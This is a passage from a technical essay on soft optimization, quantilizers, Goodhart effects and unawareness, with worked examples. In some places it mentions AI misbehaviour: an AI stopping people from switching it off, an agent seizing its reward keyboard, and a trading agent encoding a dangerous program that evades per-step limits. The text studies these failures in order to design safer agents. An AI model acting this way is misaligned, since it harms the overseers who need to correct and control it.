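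In reply, Armstrong defended realizability by defining human preferences as the output of a procedure that starts from explicit assumptions about how observations of people bear on what they value. If the set of candidates is large enough, it contains the right answer by definition. Demski still expected methods that don't assume realizability to give more robust results, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function, though he said he might not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point. Armstrong's definition removes the gap in the hypothesis space, but it moves the risk into the starting assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong about people, the agent will converge on the wrong answer, and nothing in its learning will reveal the mistake.

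Armstrong also disputed the threshold of one half, which he thinks holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If human values are fragile, so that losing one key ingredient ruins everything, the loss under A in the table might be −100. The total would then be −35.2 and the agent would reject the plan. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but preferred to assume instead that the candidates overlap because they all generalize from the same data. He wasn't sure this was enough either.

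Steep losses protect people only if the agent's version of A includes those losses. They are also hard to reconcile with Armstrong's proposal to put all goals on a common scale, because no loss on such a scale can exceed the full range. The protection then has to come from B and C having little left to gain.

Demski mentions another remedy, which is to multiply the candidate utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. Suppose each scale runs from 0 to 20 and doing nothing scores 10. The plan in the table then scores 0 under A and 18 under B and C. The product is zero, so the agent rejects the plan. Demski suspects that this rule has its own problems. It also isn't soft, since the agent maximizes the product as hard as it can.

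### Beliefs about beliefs

The *AISC team report* calls the problem with approximate beliefs a second-level Goodhart's law. Let $m(a)$ be the expected true utility of an action under ideal beliefs, and $\hat m(a)$ the agent's estimate of it. An agent that picks the action with the highest $\hat m(a)$ tends to pick one whose $\hat m(a)$ is too high, just as maximizing a raw proxy tends to select actions that the proxy overrates. The team hopes that the gap between $\hat m(a)$ and $m(a)$ is smaller than the gap between the proxy and true utility. But good plans are often very different from anything the designers have data on, and for those plans the agent's estimate comes almost entirely from its prior.

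The agent could add another layer, a distribution over the ways its beliefs might be wrong. That distribution would be approximate too, so the same problem returns one level up. The team doubts that further layers help, because $\hat m$ was already supposed to use everything the agent knows. If another layer improves it, the agent must have calculated it badly.

The mathematics mostly supports this view. Averaging over several possible priors, each weighted by its probability, gives a single prior, and the agent acts on that. A second layer therefore matters only if the resulting prior differs from the one the agent would have used without it. The difference can be large. If the agent in the scoring example had given just a 1 percent chance to one action in ten being unreliable, it would have quickly become convinced of this after seeing the 114 extreme scores. The extra layer helps there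 because it includes the correct hypothesis, which the first layer left out, but adding layers doesn't guarantee that any of them will include it.

### When the proxy leaves something out

All of this assumes that the agent has beliefs about the right things. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth considers proxies that omit part of what people value. The paper builds on a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. People want more of each feature, but resources are limited. Every feature has a lowest possible level, and the proxy ignores at least one feature.

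Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could raise its score by lowering that feature and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes.

Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is $x + y$, and resources limit the agent to states where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. A proxy that counts only $x$ leads the agent to set $y$ to zero and $x$ to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each feature, worth 6, but slightly better off if they started with 2 of each, worth 4.

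Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. Neth objects that their result requires some ignored feature to have a low enough floor, which it may not have, and that their key condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that maximizes true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its lowest level.
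- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its lowest level today, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today's.

Maximizing the proxy misses the best state under Minimal Balance and ends up worse than doing nothing under Actual Balance. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point, but Actual Balance only for the people who start with 3 of each. Both results are about where optimization ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

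Neth draws a dilemma from this. A broad utility function, sensitive to everything that matters, might capture what we value, but nobody can write it down. We can write down a narrow one that counts only money, say, but maximizing it is likely to end badly. Telling the agent to obey the axioms of decision theory doesn't help, since it can obey them while pursuing something terrible.

A Bayesian has a partial answer. Suppose the agent in Neth's example thinks there is some probability $p$ that $y$ matters as much as $x$, and otherwise not at all. It then maximizes $x + py$. With $p$ at 50 percent, it reaches a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible. Even at 10 percent it reaches 5.05, although at about 5 percent or less it still drives $y$ to zero. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong similarly argues that designers can be fairly careless about the exact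 weights as long as they include every variable that matters and treat it as the right kind of variable. If the agent omits $y$, or treats something essential as a luxury it can trade away, the Goodhart effect returns.

Neth also considers "chill optimization", which means optimizing the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. In the example, people who start with 3 of each have some resources to spare. If the agent uses those first, it can raise $x$ to 3.58 without reducing $y$, for a total of 6.58. After that, $y$ falls by more than $x$ rises. The total is back to 6 when $x$ reaches 4 and $y$ has dropped to 2, so stopping at any point before that leaves people better off than when they started.

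The difficulty is knowing when to stop. People use proxies because they can't measure true utility, so they may not be able to tell whether it is falling. Harm may appear late or have some other cause. An AI system may also prevent people from switching it off. Neth finds the approach plausible for public policy and AI, but doesn't think it solves the problem.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

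Designers could try to include so much in the proxy that nothing important is missing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much they would have to include. In the paper's model, a designer gives the agent a reward function over outcomes before the agent knows how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximizes the reward.

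A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network is dangerous because it is competent. It will rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which is probably a catastrophe. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold $T$ that lies between the useless outcome and the disastrous one.

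Let $I$ be the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be slightly above the average true reward from competently pursuing an unrelated goal, and let $\alpha$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs

$$I \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[T \log_2 \frac{T}{\varepsilon} + (1 - T)\log_2 \frac{1 - T}{1 - \varepsilon}\right]$$

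The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor $1/\alpha$ accounts for the alternatives the designer has to supply in case that outcome is impossible. With $T = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits. The bound is then under 300 kilobytes if $\alpha$ is one in a million, which is very little, but about 290 gigabytes if $\alpha$ is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains a company's software, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

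The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But human preferences about different outcomes are related. Armstrong's robot, for example, could learn from a baby that it should be careful with vases. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping doesn't help much if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. But the extended model still treats values in different groups as unrelated, so the enormous numbers are best read as showing what happens when generalization fails.

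The agent in the model also ignores some evidence that a full Bayesian would use. Doing nothing in particular is fairly safe because the world is already arranged in ways people like. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons for this: people have improved their surroundings and continue to do so, and they evolved to want things that were already there, such as oxygen. A Bayesian with a correct prior would treat the present state of the world as evidence about what people want. It could never expect to do worse than the harmless policy, because it could always choose that policy. The agent in the model can do worse because its reward function is fixed before it sees the world.

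Another remedy is to limit how strongly the agent optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law for the KL rule with a base distribution of harmless policies. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive optimization strength at which the agent does better on average than the harmless policies. The only condition is that some of those policies are, at least sometimes, truly better than others. The base distribution makes up for the inference the agent failed to make. But the theorem only establishes that a good strength exists. The gain may be tiny, and a designer who sets the strength too high could still cause a catastrophe.

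### A softer rule or a better prior

Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* offers a general reply to anyone who takes these failures as a reason for restraint. He argues that if a more conservative rule works better than maximizing a mixture, there must be a reason, and that once we know the reason, we can include it in the mixture by asking how bad the problem is and how much we would give up to avoid it.

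The scoring example shows how far this reply holds. Suppose the agent has thousands of actions and the same false certainty that only one in a thousand is unreliable. A maximizer picks an action that scores about 4 and gets about 0.6. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same false belief, and a base distribution that treats all the actions alike, averages about 1.3. If the belief had been true, the maximizer would have averaged almost 3 and the quantilizer only about 1.6. Quantilizing therefore does better on average only if the chance of this particular mistake is above roughly two in three. But anyone who could state that chance could put it into the prior, update on the scores, and beat the quantilizer in both cases.

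So whenever we can describe an error, a better prior is the better remedy. The quantilizer's advantage is that it got its 1.3 without a description of the error, using only a range of actions that are mostly all right and a value for $q$. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes to set $q$ from a bound on how far the learned goal can be trusted. That bound is also a belief and could be wrong, but it requires much less information than a full distribution over everything people might value.

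The agent in the example is certain of its mistake, so by its own estimate quantilizing loses almost half the value. Its designers may know that they often get priors wrong without knowing how they got this one wrong. If they can't fix the prior, a soft agent may be the available design with the highest expected value. Softness is then a sound choice for the designers given their beliefs, and they are themselves maximizing, but it still fails the derivation test for the agent. Demski claims only that the case for maximizing expected utility isn't clear, not that maximizing is wrong, and he suspects that adversarial Goodhart effects in particular call for randomization.

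## Possibilities that no one has thought of

A better prior can deal with any error that someone can describe, but it can hardly make an agent cautious about possibilities that no one has thought of. Those possibilities therefore look like a promising justification for mild optimization.

### Three kinds of ignorance

In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist considering that plan could be ignorant in three ways. She might know that such moths eat the cactus in seven trials out of ten, but not what will happen this time. She might have no idea how likely the moth is to eat the cactus. Or she might never have thought that the moth could become a pest and attack native plants.

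*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021), a philosophical study that uses this example, calls the last condition limited awareness, or *unawareness*. It defines an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Some people are unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept, as nineteenth-century physicists lacked the special theory of relativity. Others, like the conservationist, have overlooked it.

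Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a low probability. Evidence can raise a probability of one in a million to near certainty, but Bayes' rule can't update a probability if the possibility was never assigned one.

### "Something else"

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which just stands for "something else". The expected true utility of an action $a$ is then

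$$\mathbb{E}[V(a)] = (1 - p_a)\,K(a) + p_a\,S(a)$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that something unlisted happens, $K(a)$ is the action's expected utility if nothing unlisted happens, and $S(a)$ is its expected utility if something does. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers absolutely everything they have not thought of. They accept a more modest one, which covers whatever the agent suspects it has left out.

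The agent can sometimes estimate $p_a$ from experience. Suppose it has taken 1,000 actions, each of which brought at most one surprise, and 12 kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next action brings a new kind of surprise is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. This is because, if each of the 1,000 actions is treated in turn as the one that follows the other 999, exactly 12 of them bring a new kind of surprise. The estimate assumes that the next action resembles the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to an action unlike any of them.

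$S(a)$ is much harder to estimate. Suppose that of every 1,000 new kinds of surprise, 999 cause a loss of one unit each and the other causes a loss of a million. The average loss is then about 1,001 units. But there is a 98.8 percent chance that the 12 kinds the agent has seen all caused a loss of one unit, and the agent will then estimate the average at 1. An agent with a modest record can therefore have a fair idea of how often surprises happen but almost no idea of how bad they are on average.

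Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic. They think a policymaker can reasonably give the catch-all a negative utility because the unforeseen effects of past technologies have disrupted nature and society. Karni and Vierø (2016) also use an agent's choices to derive a utility for consequences that the agent cannot imagine. But that utility reflects how the agent feels about surprises, which may have little to do with how bad they will be.

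### When the list grows

It would help to know how much of the agent's present opinion will survive a discovery. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If $A$ and $B$ are two old possibilities that exclude each other, and $P$ and $P^+$ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, then

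$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

For example, a tenant might think there is a 60 percent chance that her rent will rise and a 40 percent chance that it won't. She then realizes that the landlord might sell the apartment, and gives that a 10 percent chance. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 54 and 36 percent, which keeps them in the ratio of three to two.

Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule because a new idea can change how old evidence bears on old possibilities. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. If someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, friendship becomes more likely relative to an affair. Similarly, learning about special relativity would have changed a physicist's opinion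 on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version of the rule based on a more fundamental principle, that the agent's new beliefs, conditional on the old list being complete, should match its old beliefs. This principle is compatible with the relativity example, since the physicist's opinion about light can stay the same on the assumption that Newton was right. It is harder to reconcile with a coin example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You think a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, so you give heads and lion 50 percent each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads stays at 50 percent, but lion might drop to 40 percent and Stonehenge take the other 10. Given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, the probability of a lion is now about 44 percent, but Bradley's principle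 requires 50.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs should survive a discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the original theory to allow a discovery to rule out old possibilities. An agent therefore can't assume that its present ranking of plans would survive a discovery.

An agent can still take future discoveries into account. Steele and Stefánsson argue that its present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have once it is more aware, provided it has such expectations and does not expect to become less rational. For example, if it expects its probability of sun to become either 60 or 20 percent, with equal likelihood, its probability now should be 40 percent. An agent that breaks this rule will accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Steele and Stefánsson defend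 a similar rule for preferences, which helps the critic of softness. If the agent in the pink-car example predicts that it would reject the vault if it were more aware, it should reject the vault now, out of ordinary caution.

### From surprises to restraint

Unconceived harms give an agent a reason to hold back only if unusual, high-scoring actions bring more surprises, or worse ones. If $p_a$ and $S(a)$ are the same for every action, the last term in the formula is a constant and the action with the highest $K(a)$ still ranks first.

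That premise is plausible for some actions. Steele and Stefánsson recommend expecting surprises when an action is unprecedented or the situation is very complex. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried at close to the scale needed. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every scenario she can list and still reject it. The plan might be worth 10 units of utility more than doing nothing if no surprise occurs, with a 5 percent chance of a surprise. Rejecting it then maximizes expected utility if she expects a surprise to make it more than 190 units worse than doing nothing.

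But surprises may also be good. Few people in the late 1960s foresaw that linking computers together would eventually let people look up most of human knowledge on their phones. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over coal didn't know that it would affect the climate less, which was one of the best reasons for their choice. To conclude that surprises will be harmful, we need some reason to expect unfamiliar changes to be bad on balance. As before, one reason is that the world is already arranged in ways people like, and another is that maximizing a proxy takes resources from whatever the proxy leaves out, which may include things nobody thought to list.

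DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we often can't tell whether the possibilities we haven't thought of would count for or against a plan. The essay is about people who want to do good for everyone, however distant in space or time. They discover new considerations through an opaque and probably biased process. Eagerness to act may lead them to think mostly of reasons for a plan, and an unacknowledged fear of risk may lead them to think mostly of reasons against it. Because they don't know the direction of the overall bias, DiGiovanni thinks they can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

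His remedy is to calculate a plan's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the gaps, and to prefer one plan to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. He applies this to research on controlling AI systems. In his illustration, which uses made-up figures, the research changes the probability that AI systems permanently disempower humans and colonize space by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. Because the research could make this outcome more or less likely, he suspends judgment.

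Suspending judgment doesn't favor milder plans, though. If neither of two plans beats the other under every reasonable assumption, the rule permits both, including the one that a proxy maximizer would choose. DiGiovanni also grants that we can usually judge well enough when our goals are local. An essay in reply, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear when we understand a choice well enough to trust our best guess. An agent asked to paint a car can probably trust its best guess until it considers using the resources of a whole galaxy.

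In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni restates the argument as the claim that we can prefer one action to another only if we expect an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, to prefer it too. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that we might infer what this idealized self would prefer indirectly, without listing the consequences ourselves. A long record of harmless use might be indirect evidence of this kind.

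### A record of harmless use

The argument is that if people have done something many times without serious harm, even the harms nobody thought of must be rare. An observer only has to recognize harm when it happens, not describe it in advance.

Suppose the car owner thinks that an untried plan has, on average, a one in 1,000 chance of causing some serious harm that nobody has listed. If she spreads her uncertainty about this rate in a standard way (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999), then after $n$ harmless uses the chance of harm on the next use falls to

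$$\frac{1}{1000 + n}$$

In a record of 100,000 harmless jobs that match the base distribution in the earlier table, 9,000 cars got a professional respray and 1,000 went into a vault afterward. The chance of unlisted harm is now one in 10,000 for the respray and one in 2,000 for the vault. If such harm would be 100 times as bad as a lasting pink car is good, the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.05. Subtracting these from the proxy scores leaves 0.98 for the respray and about 0.95 for the vault, so a plain maximizer chooses the respray.

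The Bayesian critic can therefore accept the whole argument. The belief that familiar actions are safer is an ordinary belief, and a penalty for unfamiliarity expresses it. KL-regularized choice contains such a penalty, but also something else. Its objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{B(a)}\right] + \frac{1}{\beta}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

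The expression in square brackets reduces each action's score by an amount that depends on how rare the action is under the base distribution. A Bayesian could believe that unlisted harm grows with rarity in roughly this way, and the record of harmless use supports such a penalty. The entropy term $H(p)$ rewards the agent for spreading its choice over many actions, which neither that record nor any belief about how harmful each action is would justify. At $\beta = 100$, an agent that maximized only the bracketed expression would choose the respray every time, with an adjusted score of 0.966 against 0.954 for the vault, while the full KL rule chooses the vault 22 percent of the time.

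The record may also mislead. People burned coal for centuries before most of them learned that it was changing the climate, because the harm was slow and grew with the total amount burned. In the same way, 9,000 harmless resprays are little evidence of what would happen if a billion cars were resprayed. The agent must also decide which past actions count as the same as the one it is considering. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that the same situation rarely recurs exactly in a complex environment, and that something safe in the past may not be safe now.

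### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter design an idealized agent that avoids causing unprecedented events even when its designers can't say which events they are worried about. It works as follows:

1. The agent considers a large set of models of the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates on everything it observes.
2. It keeps the most probable models until together they cover more than a set share $\rho$ of its belief, such as 95 percent.
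3. It finds the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum expected reward across the models it kept.
4. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead. It does this when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do better than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or when that worst case is zero.

Take some event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

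$$\frac{1 - \rho}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model of the world. To see what $c_E$ is, imagine a "disaster model" that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior probability is $c_E$ times that of the true model.

As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both models predict the agent's observations equally well, so no evidence can distinguish them. If $\rho$ is high enough, the agent always keeps the disaster model. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses a different plan or calls the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$, because the agent's set of models already contains disaster models for a vast number of events.

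This may require extreme pessimism. If $w$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is one in a million, the agent can ignore at most a billionth of its belief to keep the probability of failure below 1 percent. A long period under the mentor's control would help by making the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

The agent still learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor, and calls on the mentor less and less. It can also do more than imitate. If a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more tentatively, that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing the keyboard its operators use to enter its reward. As long as the agent thinks the reward might really depend on the operators' satisfaction, it expects little reward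 from seizing the keyboard in the worst case it considers.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent's set of models must include the true one (the realizability assumption), as well as models that can detect $E$ within the same limits on time and memory. Actual rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than any reward the agent receives. The designers also have to trust the mentor not to cause $E$, since the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions and lapses once $E$ has happened. The full calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The guarantee also applies to welcome events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be as reluctant to produce the first cure for a disease as to cause a new disease.

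This agent's own hypotheses cover $E$, even if its designers never thought of it, so the agent isn't unaware in the relevant sense. It isn't soft either, since it maximizes its worst case as hard as it can. An ordinary Bayesian with the same beliefs would initially give the disaster model in the numerical example a probability of one in ten million, and would often take the risk. This agent is more restrained because it lets very improbable models rule out a plan, and a defender has to justify that separately.

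### When the agent cannot form the belief

Some agents don't suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson describe such an agent as unaware of its own unawareness, and note that the missing possibilities play no part in its deliberation. It has no catch-all for them and no reason to prefer familiar actions, so softness fails the derivation test, as it did for the agent that was certain of a false prior.

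The agent's designers may realize that it has overlooked possibilities even if the agent doesn't. If they can give it a catch-all hypothesis for those possibilities and some idea of which actions are most likely to bring surprises, they should, so that it can maximize cautiously. Otherwise, they can build restraint into its decision rule. If familiar actions bring a new kind of surprise 1.2 percent of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer will meet one at most 12 percent of the time, ten times as often, and it doesn't need to estimate the danger of any particular action. The designers still need to believe that surprises from familiar actions do tolerable harm on average.

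An agent might also know that its list is incomplete but be unable to put any value on what is missing. It then can't calculate the expected utility of its actions, so the proof that it should maximize no longer applies. This doesn't show that it should be soft, but if it trusts that familiar actions are tolerable on average, it has a reason to stay close to them. Better modeling might let it estimate the missing value, and caution would then replace softness. Softness based on unawareness therefore passes the growth test only if some agents could never make that estimate, however much they learned.

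## Guarding against an adversary who hides the costs

Designers who can't say which actions are dangerous may still know roughly how much harm familiar actions do on average. Jessica Taylor's argument for the quantilizer requires little more than that. She assumes nothing about which actions cause the harm, and looks for the strategy that does best if the harm is distributed among them in the worst possible way.

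### The quantilizer theorem

In Taylor's problem, the true utility of an action is its proxy score minus a hidden cost $c(a)$, which is never negative and averages at most $k$ under the base distribution:

$$V(a) = U(a) - c(a), \qquad c(a) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_a B(a)\,c(a) \le k$$

The agent knows the scores, the base distribution and $k$, but not the costs. It chooses a strategy $p$, which gives each action a probability. An imaginary adversary sees the strategy and places the costs to do the most damage. The agent then draws its action from $p$.

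For any costs the adversary may choose,

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) = \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{B(a)}\,B(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; k \cdot \max_a \frac{p(a)}{B(a)}$$

The adversary can always reach this limit by giving a cost of $k/B(a^*)$ to the action $a^*$ with the largest ratio $p(a)/B(a)$, and zero cost to every other action. The worst-case cost of a strategy is therefore $k$ times its largest ratio $p(a)/B(a)$. If the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the worst-case cost has no limit.

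For a $q$-quantilizer that ratio is at most $1/q$, so its expected cost is at most $k/q$. No other strategy that keeps every ratio at or below $1/q$ has a higher expected score. Such a strategy can give each action $a$ a probability of at most $B(a)/q$. It scores highest by giving the best action this maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The best strategy against this adversary is therefore a quantilizer for some value of $q$, unless it guarantees less than doing nothing, in which case the agent should do nothing.

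### A hundred actions

Suppose the base distribution makes 100 actions equally likely, their scores run from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and $k$ is 0.1. The adversary can then divide a total cost of 10 among the actions.

A maximizer always takes the action that scores 1.00. The adversary puts the whole cost there, so the maximizer's guarantee is only −9. An agent that imitates the base distribution scores 0.505 on average and pays 0.1 wherever the costs are, so it can count on 0.405. A quantilizer's average score is $1.005 - q/2$, so its guarantee is

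$$1.005 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

This expression is largest when $q$ is near $\sqrt{2k}$. With $k$ at 0.1, the best choice is to draw from the top 45 actions, which gives a score of 0.78, a worst-case cost of 0.222 and a guarantee of about 0.558.

| Average hidden cost, k | Best q | Quantilizer's guarantee | Imitator's guarantee | Maximizer's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −49 |
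| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.558 | 0.405 | −9 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.805 | 0.485 | −1 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

The more the designers trust the proxy, the harder the agent can safely optimize. If $k$ is below 0.0001, it should simply maximize.

An agent can't get the same protection by always taking some modest action, because the adversary can put a cost of 10 on whichever action the agent chooses. The problem gets worse as the designers describe the options in finer detail. With 10,000 actions spread over the same range of scores, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −999, while the best quantilizer's is still about 0.55. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, any agent that settles on a single action has no guarantee, even if it chose that action by weighing its score against its resemblance to human behavior.

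This case for mild optimization depends on the adversary. Suppose the agent instead believes that a single cost of 10 is equally likely to fall on any of the 100 actions. Every action then has an expected cost of 0.1. Mild optimization is a mistake for this agent, because maximizing has an expected payoff of 0.9 and 0.45-quantilizing only 0.68.

There is also a set of costs against which the quantilizer does as well as any Bayesian could. The adversary can give each of the top 45 actions just enough cost to lower its true utility to 0.558, which uses up the whole 10. An agent that knew these costs could do no better than 0.558 and would get exactly that from any of the 45, so it would be indifferent between picking a particular one and choosing among them at random.

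Randomizing helps only against an adversary who can learn the agent's strategy but must place the costs without seeing which action the agent drew. If the adversary could see the draw first, whichever action the agent drew would cost 10, so the agent should take the one with the highest score.

### Decisions that add up

The theorem covers a single choice, and the probability ratios multiply when an agent makes several. A quantilizer with $q = 0.125$ makes some actions eight times as likely as they are under the base distribution. Over two separate decisions, it makes some pairs of actions 64 times as likely.

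This does no harm if the cost of a pair is the sum of two separate costs, because the expected total is still at most eight times that of the base distribution. But some harms come from a combination. For example, an AI system might buy or sell one share every minute, where a human would be equally likely to do either. Another computer might record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then run the record as a program after a million trades. No trade would be more than twice as likely as it would be for a human, but the whole series could encode a dangerous program that a human would almost never produce by chance.

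An agent can avoid this by quantilizing over entire plans instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* keeps the decisions step by step and assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty that adds up over time, which does not cover harms like the one in the trading example. Under that assumption, its algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

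### When the score leaves out benefits as well

In Taylor's problem, the score can be too high for an action but never too low. Carey's *robust reward problem* drops this restriction. The score may leave out something good or bad about each action, and the designers know only that the omitted part averages at least $-k$ under human demonstrations. This bound reflects the idea that a teacher who forgets to put something into the score should still demonstrate it.

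Suppose an action can be better than its score by at most some amount $c$, but worse by any amount. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but the agent has to be softer, because only the average matters and the adversary can use small benefits on many actions to offset a larger cost on one. Carey's bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

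In the example with 100 actions and $k = 0.1$, hidden benefits of up to 0.1 raise the best $q$ from 0.45 to 0.63 and lower the guarantee from 0.558 to 0.473. With hidden benefits of up to 0.4, no quantilizer does better than imitation.

If losses are limited but benefits are not, quantilizing is never the best choice. Suppose no action can be more than 0.5 worse than its score. Maximizing then guarantees at least 0.5, and imitation still guarantees 0.405. But the 0.45-quantilizer never takes the bottom 55 actions, so the adversary can offset a loss of 0.5 on every action in the top 45 with a large benefit on one of the bottom 55, which reduces the quantilizer's guarantee to 0.28. Any strategy between the two extremes has a guarantee no better than a weighted average of theirs, so the agent should either maximize or imitate. In this example, it should maximize as long as the largest possible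 loss is below 0.595.

If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. An agent that departs from it must take some action more often and another less often. The adversary can make the first action terrible and the second wonderful, by amounts that cancel out under the base distribution, so the agent's loss has no limit.

This last case is a realistic worry for a system with broad powers, because ordinary human actions can have large effects that nobody foresees. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000 units. People break even on average, but if the top tenth by score all happen to be harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm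 every time. Taylor's assumption fits limited tasks better, where doing moderately better than a person is enough and the person's success doesn't depend on large benefits that the score leaves out.

### The adversary behind a KL penalty

KL-regularized choice also has a matching adversary. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that an agent with a KL penalty chooses as if an opponent could subtract costs from its scores, at a price that rises exponentially with the size of the cost. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the price into a limit on which costs the adversary may choose:

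$$\sum_a B(a)\,e^{\beta c(a)} \le 1$$

Here $c(a)$ can be negative, in which case the adversary raises the score. The proof that this gives the KL penalty is short. For any strategy $p$ and any costs within the limit,

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{B(a)\,e^{\beta c(a)}}{p(a)} \le \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a B(a)\,e^{\beta c(a)} \le 0$$

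The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the expected cost is at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,B)$. The adversary reaches this maximum by setting

$$c(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{B(a)}$$

These costs are within the limit because they make the sum exactly 1. The agent's worst-case expected utility is therefore its expected score minus the KL penalty, which is what KL-regularized choice maximizes.

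When the agent plays its best strategy, the adversary's worst costs make every action equally good. In the pink-car example with $\beta$ at 10, the adversary adds 0.03 to the score of painting by hand and takes 0.02 from the sprayer, 0.06 from the professional respray and 0.07 from the vault. Each plan is then worth about 0.93. Ortega and Lee note that this indifference is typical of an equilibrium between two players who randomize.

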